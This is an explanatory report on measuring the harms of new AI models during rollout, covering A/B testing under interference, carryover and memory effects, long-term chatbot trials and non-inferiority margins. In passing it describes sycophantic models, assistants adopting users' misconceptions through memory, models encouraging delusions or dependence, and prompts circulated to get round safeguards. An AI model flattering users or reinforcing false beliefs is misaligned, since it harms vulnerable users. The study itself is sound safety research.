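Karrer and colleagues found that assigning individual users exaggerated the effect of a new ranking on Facebook's job board. The ranking promoted jobs that nobody had applied for, and the team counted applications to those jobs. Once someone with the new ranking had applied for a job, a control user's later application to it no longer counted, so the ranking lowered the control group's count as well as raising the count for users who had it. The measured increase was 71.8% when Facebook assigned individuals, but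 49.7% when it assigned whole commuting zones, areas in which people tend to live and work.

The margin of error also grew, from 5.1 percentage points to 17.8. Narrowing a margin from 17.8 points to 5.1 normally takes about 12 times as much data.

### Assigning whole organisations

If people mostly affect others in their own organisation, the developer can give everyone there the same model. Google does this on its cloud computing service, where developers work together on shared projects. Yoon (2018), in *Designing A/B tests in a collaboration network*, gives the procedure:

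1. Connect users who share projects, and find the separate networks that result.
2. Sort the networks into groups of similar size and usage.
3. To put 5% of networks on each version, draw 10% from every group at random and split them evenly. Everyone in a network gets the same version.
4. Update the networks every day and assign any new ones.

Yoon simulated the results on Google Cloud's real network. Assigning each project separately gave the narrowest range of estimates, but they were so biased that the 95% confidence intervals excluded the true effect even when each connected user passed on only 1/64 of the direct effect. Assigning whole networks left no visible bias but made the estimates less precise. Sorting the networks by size and usage recovered some of the lost precision.

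The loss of power is worse for rare harms. In the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, *m* is now the number of messages from a whole organisation. If *m* is 10,000 and ρ is 0.001, the test needs 11 times as many messages. Detecting a doubling in the rate of harm from 1 to 2 per 100,000 messages would then take about 26 million messages per model instead of 2.4 million, even with a perfect grader.

This method suits Google's business customers because they keep their projects private, so the service contains many small, separate networks. An AI developer could use it too, with companies that buy its assistant, but the results might not hold for people who use the assistant at home. The candidate could also change the networks. If it encourages people to share more work, some will start projects with users in the other group.

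### Why public platforms lack clean clusters

On a public platform, nearly everyone is connected through friends of friends, so the developer has to divide the network into clusters of people with many links to one another and ignore the links between clusters. In *Detecting Network Effects*, Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues did this for LinkedIn, whose network had hundreds of millions of members. Only 36% of connections fell inside a cluster when they used 1,000 clusters of about 44,000 members each, and 21% when they used 10,000 smaller ones.

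If harm spreads evenly through these connections, and *q* is the share of them inside clusters, a test that assigns whole clusters measures

*b* + *q* × *c*

In the earlier example, the 1,000 large clusters would give an estimate of 1 + 0.36 × 4 ≈ 2.4, and the 10,000 smaller ones about 1.8. Both are better than 1, but still far below 5.

Facebook's test of reply buttons had a similar shortfall. When it assigned clusters of people who often interacted through stories, emoji replies received fell by a clear 6.4%, but emoji replies sent fell by 23.8%. Each reply sent is also a reply received, so a full rollout would presumably have reduced both by about the same amount. The clusters contained only about 40% of the links between users.

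Larger clusters contain more of the links between people, but there are fewer clusters to compare. *Causal clustering* (2023) found in several Facebook networks that using more clusters reduced random error but increased bias. Saveski and colleagues measured the loss of precision by running two tests side by side, each on 10% of LinkedIn's members. One test assigned members individually, and the other assigned whole clusters from the 3,000 into which the researchers had divided the full membership. Even after they subtracted each member's earlier activity to reduce noise, the standard error was about five times as large in the cluster test as in the individual one. Matching the individual test's precision would have taken about 27 times as many clusters of the same size, and LinkedIn doesn't have that many members.

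Running both tests together can also show whether there is interference, because without it the two estimates should agree. In a second LinkedIn experiment, the cluster estimate was more than twice the individual one. Saveski and colleagues report a p-value of 0.048 for the gap, but the difference and standard error in the same table give a value above 0.5, so the experiment is weak evidence of interference. Facebook's test of reply buttons is stronger evidence. The share of story creators who received any feedback fell by 0.91% when Facebook assigned clusters and by 0.05% when it assigned individuals, with margins of error below 0.1 percentage points. On the job board, the gap between the two estimates was only slightly larger than its margin of error.

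### Giving clusters different shares of the candidate

The developer can instead measure *b* and *c* separately by varying the share of people who have the candidate from cluster to cluster. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) defines a "randomized saturation design" as one in which the developer first assigns each cluster a share at random, then randomly chooses that share of the cluster's people to receive the candidate.

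Suppose 200 companies use the assistant, and their employees affect only their own colleagues. The developer gives the candidate to 25% of employees in half of the companies and to 75% in the rest. With the same values of *a*, *b* and *c*, the rates of harm per 100,000 messages are:

| Share of employees with the candidate | Candidate users | Current-model users |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 3 |
| 75% | 6 | 5 |

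Within each kind of company, candidate users suffer 1 more case than current-model users, so *b* is 1. Current-model users suffer 2 more cases in the 75% companies than in the 25% companies. The share differs by 0.5, so *c* is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The full-rollout effect is *b* + *c* = 5.

This calculation assumes that harm rises linearly with the share of people in a company who have the candidate. If a problem appears only when nearly everyone has it, the companies at 75% may show no sign of the problem. The developer could add some companies at 0% and 100%, but this would leave fewer companies at each share.

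The estimate of *c* is also much less precise than the estimate of *b*, because it compares different companies rather than colleagues in the same one. If there is no interference, the developer will have lost precision without any benefit. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) gives formulas for calculating statistical power beforehand and analyses this possible loss.

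A safety team may care less about the average effect than about whether having colleagues on the candidate model makes anyone on the current model much worse off. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) provides a test of the null hypothesis that no such effect exceeds a limit chosen in advance. Rejecting it is evidence that at least one person's effect exceeds the limit, but failing to reject it doesn't show that everyone's effect is within the limit.

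### Testing for interference as the rollout grows

A staged rollout already changes the share of users who have the candidate. If there is no interference and nothing else changes the candidate's effect, the difference between the groups should stay about the same from stage to stage. Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, turn this idea into a formal test:

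1. Take users who had the candidate at both the 10% and the 25% stage, and pair each with a similar user who had the current model at both.
2. Calculate the difference in outcomes within each pair at each stage, and how much the average difference changed.
3. Swap the two stages at random within pairs, recalculate the change, and repeat this many times. If the real change is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, interference is a likely cause.

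LinkedIn used the test on a feature that improved the information advertisers use to choose their audience. When few members had the feature, advertisers found those members more easily, so they were shown more advertisements than the control group. As more members got it, this difference shrank, because the advertisers' total budget barely grew. Comparing the 10% and 25% stages revealed strong interference.

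LinkedIn has a slower method that avoids this problem by splitting advertisers' budgets between two halves of the market, but teams could wait weeks for a turn. It therefore runs the test after the 25% stage and uses the results to decide which features should go first.

This test assumes outside events affect everyone equally and the effects of one stage don't carry over into the next. It would also miss the harm in the earlier example, where the difference between the groups is 1 at every stage. In that example, harm among current-model users rises from 2.4 per 100,000 messages at the 10% stage to 3.0 at the 25% stage. Detecting that rise would take about 12 million messages per stage, and the developer still couldn't distinguish it from a seasonal change.

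Han and colleagues offer another test that handles seasonal changes. Among people whose own model stayed the same, it checks whether outcomes changed more for those who had more of their contacts switch to the candidate. The test is valid even if the developer is wrong about who affects whom, but a bad guess makes it less likely to detect an effect.

The test may have little power even with a good guess. If the developer assigns individuals at random, someone with 100 contacts will nearly always have between 16 and 34 of them on the candidate at the 25% stage, so there is little variation to learn from. If a slow server affects everyone equally, there is no variation. In simulations on a friendship network of 1,657 people at a US college, the test became more powerful when it used data from more stages.

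*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows how a developer can estimate the full-rollout effect itself without knowing who is connected to whom. The developer tracks the average outcome of the whole population as the share of users with the candidate grows, instead of comparing the two groups, and then extends the curve to 100%. In the example, the average is 2 per 100,000 before the rollout and 2.5 when 10% of users have the candidate. A straight line through these points reaches 7 at 100%, so the estimated effect is 5, which is correct.

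But extending the line from 10% to 100% multiplies every error by ten. Even with 20 million messages before the rollout and 20 million at the 10% stage, the margin of error is about 2.9. If a seasonal change raises the average by only 0.5 between the two measurements, the estimate doubles from 5 to 10. This is a serious problem for AI models, because Williams and colleagues found that the misbehaviour rates of OpenAI's models often vary considerably while the same model is in use.

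The developer must also assume a shape for the curve. A straight line is right if each person's influence simply adds to everyone else's. If the effect depends on combinations of up to five people, the developer needs a more complicated curve and at least six measurements, including one before the rollout. Cortez and colleagues say their method generally doesn't cover threshold effects, such as harm that begins only when most of a person's contacts have the candidate. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) combines the method with cluster assignment, which may improve the estimate if the developer knows something about the network.

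### When both models learn from the same data

Recommendation systems, which choose the videos or posts that people see, often learn continuously from what users do. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a large system that recommended more recently published content in a quarter of countries. The algorithm stayed the same in the other countries, but it learned from data from all countries.

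People in the control countries also began to consume more new content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of people in countries that had the new algorithm, probably because the new algorithm's users had revealed which new items were worth watching. In countries with the new algorithm, overlap made almost no difference, so the influence was mainly from those countries to the control countries. This evidence is a correlation across countries, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fully rigorous.

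They also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, sharing data made an algorithm appear nearly ten times as successful as it would have been alone. Training each algorithm only on its own group's data reduced the bias, as did assigning whole clusters of users. But separating the data creates a new bias because each algorithm has less to learn from. A candidate with 1% of users would learn from 1% of the data and could look worse than it would after a full rollout. Giving both algorithms equally large groups helps, but having less data may still affect one more than the other.

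*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that, for algorithms that repeatedly choose among a few options, sharing data can even make the worse algorithm win. Suppose one kind of answer satisfies 80% of users and another satisfies 20%. A "greedy" algorithm tries each once, then always picks the one with the better record. There is a 4% chance that the good answer fails its first trial and the bad one succeeds. In that case, the greedy algorithm uses the bad answer forever, because the good one's record stays at zero.

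In an A/B test with shared data, the greedy algorithm can learn from another algorithm that keeps trying both answers. It soon finds the good one, while only the other algorithm's users keep getting the bad one as part of the experiments. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in the test, but after a full rollout it would no longer have the other algorithm's data to learn from.

Li and colleagues propose checking whether the average result across all users gets worse as the apparently better algorithm receives more traffic. If it does, the comparison may be backwards. This check would catch the earlier example with *b* = −1 and *c* = 4, where the candidate always looks safer than the current model but total harm rises at each stage. As with Cortez and colleagues' method, a change over time could cause a false alarm or hide a real problem.

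A chat model that stays fixed during the test can't learn from the other group's users, but both models may share a safety filter that changes during the test. If the candidate produces a new kind of dangerous answer and the developer trains the filter to block it, the filter will protect users of both models. To learn how safe the current model would have been without the candidate's failures, the developer would need a separate filter for each model.

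### Effects that reach both groups

Some effects spread so widely that no way of dividing one platform's users into groups can measure them. Suppose someone finds a prompt that gets round the candidate's safeguards and posts it on a public forum. If the prompt also works on the current model, misuse rises in both groups. Attackers may also ignore a model with 10,000 users and start working on it only when it has a million, so they may have no methods to share until the rollout is over.

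Public norms can change in the same way. If most people come to trust an assistant's medical answers, pharmacies may stop staffing their advice lines, which would affect Maria whichever model she uses. A canary release to 1% of users wouldn't change what pharmacies do. Assigning whole countries to one model or the other could capture some national changes, but there are few countries to compare, and forums and news cross borders.

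A model's effects can also spread beyond the platform. Even if OpenAI had randomly assigned its long-running model to half of its staff, comparing the two halves would have missed the influence on Claude Opus, which belonged to neither group. To find such effects, a developer has to look outside its test, for example by tracking where people reuse a model's code or post ways around its safeguards. The developer can then see that an effect has spread, but it can't measure the effect's size without an unaffected group for comparison.

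## Effects that carry over, build up or wear off

A user's outcome this week can depend on the model they had last week, as well as on the models other people have. The results of a test that lasts a few days may therefore not hold in the months after a full rollout, even if they are accurate for those days.

### Four patterns over time

The table gives invented results for four candidate models. Each figure is the candidate group's result minus the current group's.

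| Pattern | Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty that fades | Satisfaction, out of 100 | +8 | +4 | +1 | 0 |
| Initial resistance that fades | Satisfaction, out of 100 | −4 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| Carryover, with both groups on the current model from week 3 | False claims per 1,000 conversations | +5 | +5 | +1 | 0 |
| Harm that accumulates | Dependent users per 10,000 | +1 | +2 | +4 | +8 |

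A one-week test would lead developers to overrate the model whose novelty fades and reject the one that people need time to get used to. In a group of 10,000, it would show one extra dependent user, too few to distinguish from chance. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) calls the delayed benefit of a feature that users must first learn a "primacy effect", and warns that companies often treat short-term results as long-term ones.

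Misbehaviour rates may show a novelty effect too. If people spend a new model's first days trying to make it break its rules, the rate will start high and fall as they go back to ordinary questions.

### How one model's influence reaches the next

Effects can carry over most directly through the conversation itself. In one of Khraishi and colleagues' experiments on switching models, the models answered ten questions about a story that stayed in view throughout. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored about 4.5 points lower out of 100 on the last question when GPT-5-nano had answered the first nine. It could have reread the story, but the researchers think that models sometimes treat earlier answers as settled. In the same way, the current model might repeat a mistake that the candidate made about Maria's medicines. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each answer and checking the first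 answer after a switch.

Many assistants also keep notes about a user between conversations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems on artificial conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked the model a related question that it had answered correctly without any history, and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only notes from Mem0, one of the memory systems. On science and medicine, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. The notes tended to include what the user believed but omit the context that corrected it.

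This mostly shows a user's own beliefs carrying over. But a memory system called Zep also preserved some of the earlier assistant's attitude. On the moral dilemmas, the later model adopted the user's error 24.8% of the time if the earlier assistant had been supportive and 15.7% if it had been critical. With Mem0, the earlier assistant's attitude made almost no difference. So whether a flattering candidate affects the next model's answers depends on how the memory system works.

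Evidence from real users is thinner. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

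A delusion could grow the same way if a user states a false belief, the memory stores the belief but not the assistant's objection, and the next conversation starts from there. Bensal and colleagues didn't test delusions, so this mechanism is plausible but unmeasured.

### Why random switching can hide most of the harm

Suppose the harm in each turn of a conversation depends on the model writing now and on the model that wrote the previous turn:

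harm in a turn = *a* + *b* × (1 if the candidate writes this turn, otherwise 0) + *d* × (1 if the candidate wrote the previous turn, otherwise 0)

Let *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *d* = 3, all per 1,000 answers.

| Previous turn | This turn | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| current | current | 1 |
| current | candidate | 3 |
| candidate | current | 4 |
| candidate | candidate | 6 |

Someone who always uses the candidate has a harm rate of 6, and someone who always uses the current model has a rate of 1, so the full-rollout effect is 5.

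If a coin toss picks the model for each turn, half of each model's turns come right after a candidate turn. The candidate's average is (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5 and the current model's is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, so the measured difference is 2. This is only *b*, because the candidate's delayed harm raises both averages equally.

Strict alternation is worse because it makes the candidate look safer by 1. Every candidate turn follows a current-model turn and has a rate of 3, while every current-model turn follows a candidate turn and has a rate of 4.

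The developer can recover the right answer from the coin-toss data by comparing only turns that follow a turn by the same model, which gives 6 − 1 = 5. This discards half the turns. If a model's influence lasts five turns instead of one, only one turn in 32 is usable.

### Longer blocks and washout periods

It is usually better to keep each model for longer. If the developer tosses the coin once for every block of *L* turns, only the first turn of a block can follow the other model. That turn shows an average difference of 2 and the others show 5, so the test reports

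(2 + 5 × (*L* − 1)) / *L* = 5 − 3/*L*

With blocks of ten turns, the estimate is 4.7. If the developer also ignores the first turn of each block, the estimate is 5. The ignored stretch is called a washout period, or "burn-in". During it, people already have the new model, but their results don't count until the old model's influence has faded.

The statistician William Cochran formally described the risk of carryover in 1939, according to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*. Carryover matters most in switchbacks, which move a whole group back and forth between models. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* shows that when carryover fades by a steady proportion over time, the error in a standard switchback of length *T* shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/3), compared with *T*^(−1/2) if there were no carryover. Halving the error therefore requires an experiment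 eight times as long, instead of four. With well-chosen burn-in periods, the experiment needs to be only a little more than four times as long.

But long blocks leave few random choices. A 60-day test has 60 blocks to assign if each lasts one day, but only six if each lasts ten days. There are only 20 ways to choose three of those six for the candidate, so even a perfect separation between the models would occur by chance one time in 20. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that a test may collect many observations and still have little power, because power also depends on the length of the blocks and on how much of each one the developer discards.

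If a developer alternates between two models every 12 hours, one of them may always run at night. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* warns that any fixed block length creates a regular pattern, which can coincide with working routines or other experiments, and proposes blocks of random length.

None of this helps much when carryover lasts for months. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) finds that if carryover lasts about as long as the test, the estimates are still unbiased in theory but usually too variable to be useful. A two-day washout may be long enough for Maria to lose a writing habit she picked up from the candidate, but not emotional dependence or a false belief about her illness.

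The switch itself can also distress users. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for attachment to chatbots, cites an analysis that documented grief in an online community of people with AI partners when one model version replaced another. A switchback could count that grief as harm done by the new version.

### How Google measured what users had learned

Google faced a similar problem with advertising. People who see many poor advertisements may learn to ignore them, which Google calls "ads blindness". In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain why a long A/B test didn't reveal this. Showing more advertisements immediately changes the number of clicks, and this effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. Even small variations in it could hide the slow change in users' habits.

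Google therefore ended each test with a "post-period" in which both groups saw the same advertisements. Any remaining difference had to come from what the two groups had seen before. To follow the change as it happened, Google also drew a fresh group each day from people who normally saw the usual advertisements, and showed them the new version for that day only. The long-term group saw the same version as the fresh group but had been seeing it for much longer.

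These studies usually lasted about three months. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The research paper *Focus on the Long-Term*, the source for this account, reports that the change depended on the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years, a change that might have looked like a mistake in short tests of revenue.

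An AI developer could use a post-period too. Suppose that after two months, 1.8% of candidate users and 1.0% of current-model users show signs of emotional dependence. The developer then gives both groups the current model, and a month later the figures are 1.3% and 1.0%. The remaining gap of 0.3 points comes from earlier use of the candidate, although some of it may be distress at losing that model. Old notes in the assistant's memory could also contribute, so the developer needs to decide beforehand whether to clear them.

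Staggered start dates can show the effect of longer use without taking the candidate away from anyone. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) suggests splitting the treated users in two, giving one half the new version later, and comparing the halves on the same day once both have it. A staged rollout creates the same stagger if the developer chooses each stage's users at random, because people who joined at the 1% stage have had the candidate for longer than those who joined at 25%. The first group is small, though, so it can reveal only common effects.

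The same paper describes a check that needs fewer resources and tests for a steady trend in the effect from day to day. It detected novelty effects in many experiments, mostly ones whose teams hadn't expected any. But other changes, such as the end of a weekend, can look like fading novelty in this check.

The developer can also measure the effects of months of use by keeping a random group, perhaps 1% of users, on the old model after everyone else has moved. Unlike a post-period, this long-term comparison group shows the whole difference between the two models as it grows. The candidate can still affect this group, though, because its members read emails and documents that the candidate wrote for other people.

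Companies that don't want to wait can try to predict later effects from measurements taken in a short test, as *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* does. This works if the early measurements keep the same relationship to the later outcome, which trials of chatbots give some reason to doubt.

### What month-long chatbot trials have found

Three large trials have randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot for several weeks. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the earliest, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a model behaved like a friend. The third is the main study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel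 more effortful and less satisfying*.

| Trial | People | Use | What the researchers randomised | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 recruited | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; personal, non-personal or free topics | 981 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | Five levels of friendliness; emotional or political topics; memory or none | 1,820 |
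| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 1,364 | 12 conversations over three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI | 84% with AI, 90% without |

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people ended the month slightly less lonely on average, but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it to compare them with, and holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who talked to it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, and may have talked for longer because they were lonely.

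Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But voice had increased that time, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice, so adjusting for it lost some of the benefit of random assignment.

The trial also first measured dependence at the end of week one, so it missed whatever had built up by then. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), says that 28 days may be too short to measure meaningful changes in wellbeing.

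In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the novelty of the friendlier versions had worn off and so had people's resistance to the colder ones.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, the researchers asked people how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose over the month in all groups, and faster among people using the friendlier versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Still, anyone forecasting attachment from how much people liked the model would have wrongly expected it to fall.

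The same trial found no effect of friendliness on emotional or social health. The null result for emotional health is informative because the confidence interval excludes average effects larger than about 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional topics finished in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people in a separate study, who had only one conversation, suggests that this gap arose because the political discussions helped, not because the emotional ones did harm, but the researchers hadn't randomised people between the two studies.

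In the sycophancy trial, people who used the flattering AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in time spent with others, intellectual humility or how understood people felt by others. Participants felt increasingly understood by the AI, even though the researchers erased its chat history after every conversation. That change must have built up in the participants, so clearing the model's memory would not remove it.

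Smaller comparisons have had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using a companion chatbot for three weeks with playing word games for three weeks, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites a six-week study in which a wellness chatbot improved students' wellbeing compared with having no chatbot, and another study in which texting a chatbot relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. These results are compatible because each study compared the chatbot with a different alternative. In a rollout, the relevant alternative is the current model.

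Finding no average effect also does not rule out rare, severe harm. At the rate OpenAI estimated in October 2025, a sample the size of Kirk and colleagues' would include one or two people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

By comparison, OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day and monitored it for two more. At the pace Kirk and colleagues measured, three conversations, one a day, would reduce an 11-point novelty advantage only to about 10 points. Those few days were enough to reveal the flattery, but OpenAI would have needed at least a month to learn whether it made users dependent.

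OpenAI later promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback. That should correct for novelty effects, but it may not reveal dependence, since people can grow more attached to a model while enjoying it less.

### People who leave before the end

The longer a test runs, the more people leave it, and they may leave because of the model. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the candidate distresses 100 of them while the current model distresses 50. If 60 of the candidate's distressed users quit, along with 10 of the current model's, the developer sees 40 cases among 940 people and 40 among 990. The rates are then 4.3% and 4.0%, even though the candidate distressed twice as many people. Departures can also make the candidate look more harmful than it is, if attached users stay and bored ones leave.

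A simple check is to assume first that none of the missing people were harmed, and then that all of them were. Suppose 10% of the people who finished a trial were harmed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the share among everyone who had at least one conversation would be between 9% and 18%. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, where only 39% of recruits finished, it would be between 4% and 65%. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the estimate from the second trial depends far more on assumptions about the missing people.

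The OpenAI and MIT researchers also excluded anyone who missed the daily survey more than three days in a row, even if they had not quit. This rule removes people who forgot, but also anyone who took a week off because the conversations were upsetting.

The sycophancy trial instead followed the "intention-to-treat" principle, which counts people in their assigned group however much they used the AI. The researchers handled missing answers with a statistical model that assumes people who left would have answered like those who stayed and had given similar answers until then. The assumption fails if something bad happens after someone's last survey and makes them quit. Drop-out rates were similar across the three AI groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group.

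All three trials paid participants, which kept some who would otherwise have stopped. In a real rollout, users can leave at any time, and a few will use the model for hours a day. The developer should therefore treat leaving as an outcome and ask a random sample of those who left why.

### Keeping people on a model that may harm them

Every extra week of a test makes the estimate more precise, but if the candidate is harmful, it also harms more people. If the old model turns out to be worse, the long-term comparison group is harmed instead, because it still uses that model. A developer can't justify leaving 1% of its users exposed to a known danger just to keep a useful baseline.

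Consent makes long tests easier to defend. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by OpenAI researchers, says that a platform's users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent, explained the study's aims afterwards, and gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. But people who agree to such a study may be less vulnerable than those who don't, and the safeguards may prevent some of the harm that an ordinary release would cause.

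A developer that stops a test because of harm can move everyone to the safer model and, with their consent, keep following both groups. This is Google's post-period method. It shows which harms persist, without further exposing anyone to the harmful model. It can't show what another six months on that model would have done, and the developer should accept not knowing this when the harm is serious.

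## Which causal claims about safety a rollout can support

A shadow deployment, a canary release and an A/B test can each support narrow claims about a new model's safety if certain assumptions hold, but none of them can establish that the model is safe.

| Design | Does the misbehaviour occur? | How often? | More often than with the current model? | Does the candidate harm people more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
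| Shadow deployment or replay | Yes, if the setup matches the product | Yes for single answers, if future conversations resemble the copied ones | Yes for single answers, if the grader treats both models alike | No, because users never see the answers |
| Canary release | Yes, if a user or grader notices it | Yes for the canary users, if graders read a random sample of their conversations | Only if a similar group uses the current model over the same weeks | Only with such a group, and only for harm that appears quickly |
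| A/B test | Yes, if it is common enough to reach the test group | Yes for the people in the test, if the grader is accurate | Yes, if users don't affect one another and the grader treats both models alike | Yes for harm the developer measures, if it appears before the test ends and departures don't distort the groups |
| Interleaved comparison | Yes, if it shows within one answer or conversation | Only if having both models doesn't change how people use either | Yes, if one model's influence doesn't carry over to the other | Rarely, because each person uses both models |

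### Worse than the current model, or safe?

A well-run A/B test can establish a causal claim such as "the candidate caused more false claims to have checked something than the current model did among these users in March." One serious case can refute the claim that the candidate is safe, but no test result can prove it, because it covers every kind of harm, every user and every later month, and sets an absolute standard rather than a comparison with the current model.

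People confuse the two claims most easily when a test finds no difference. Take an A/B test with 2 million messages per model and 20 cases of harm in each group. The measured difference is zero. But counts like these vary by chance, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about √(20 + 20) ≈ 6.3 cases. The 95% interval for the difference in rates is therefore

±1.96 × 6.3 / 2,000,000 ≈ ±0.6 per 100,000 messages

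On a service that handles a billion messages a day, the candidate could still cause some 6,000 more harms a day than the current model, or 6,000 fewer. If both models cause harm at the rate the test found, each would cause about 10,000 harms a day.

### Non-inferiority margins

A guardrail that makes the candidate show it isn't worse by more than a stated margin is called a non-inferiority test. Formally, the developer presumes that the increase in harm is at least as large as the margin, Δ:

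null hypothesis: (candidate's rate) − (current model's rate) ≥ Δ

The candidate passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. With 20 harms in each group, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the increase is 1.645 × 6.3 / 2,000,000, or about 0.52 per 100,000. The candidate would pass with a margin of 1 per 100,000 and narrowly fail with a margin of 0.5.

The table shows how much traffic the test needs if both models cause harm once in 100,000 messages and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing the candidate.

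| Margin per 100,000 messages | Extra harms a day at a billion messages | Messages needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 4.9 million |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 124 million |

Choosing a row means deciding how many more people a new model is allowed to hurt. The developer can't derive that margin from statistics and should set it before the test.

Small increases can also add up. If ten updates in a row each raise the rate by 0.3 per 100,000, each is within a margin of 0.5, but together they raise the rate from 1 to 4. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this "biocreep". A developer can guard against it by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older model, or by setting an absolute limit on the rate.

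Even a single comparison with the current model is weak evidence that a candidate is safe if the current model is harmful. Suppose the current model encourages delusions in 20% of its conversations with people who show signs of psychosis. Given enough data, a candidate that does so in 19% will pass the comparison, and the developer can truthfully report an improvement.

Drug trials partly avoid this problem because the standard drug has usually already outperformed a placebo. AI developers seldom have an equivalent result for the model they are replacing. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the "deployment effect" of having a system at all from the "retraining effect" of replacing one version with the next. A rollout that compares the candidate with the current model estimates only the effect of the replacement. If both models make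 users lonelier by the same amount, the estimated effect on loneliness is zero.

### A randomised study in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of having a system compared with not having one. The system, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reads a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but makes all the decisions.

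Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study included 57 clinicians with the tool, who handled 20,589 visits, and 49 without it, who handled 18,990. AI Consult ran in shadow mode for the clinicians without it, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

A panel of 108 doctors then graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits and one fewer diagnostic error in every 18.

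This is strong evidence for a causal claim because Penda randomly chose who got the tool, both groups worked in the same clinics over the same weeks, and the graders didn't know who had it. The figures imply that more than half of the visits without the tool contained a treatment error by the graders' standard. A few thousand visits were enough to measure a change in something so common, but would be too few to measure a change in a harm that occurs once in 100,000 visits.

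Evidence about patients' health is weaker. Fewer than 39% of patients answered the follow-up calls, in which 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. If we treat the patients as independent, the true difference could range from 1.1 percentage points lower with the tool to 0.1 points higher. The study therefore didn't show that patients recovered more often, but it didn't rule out a useful benefit either.

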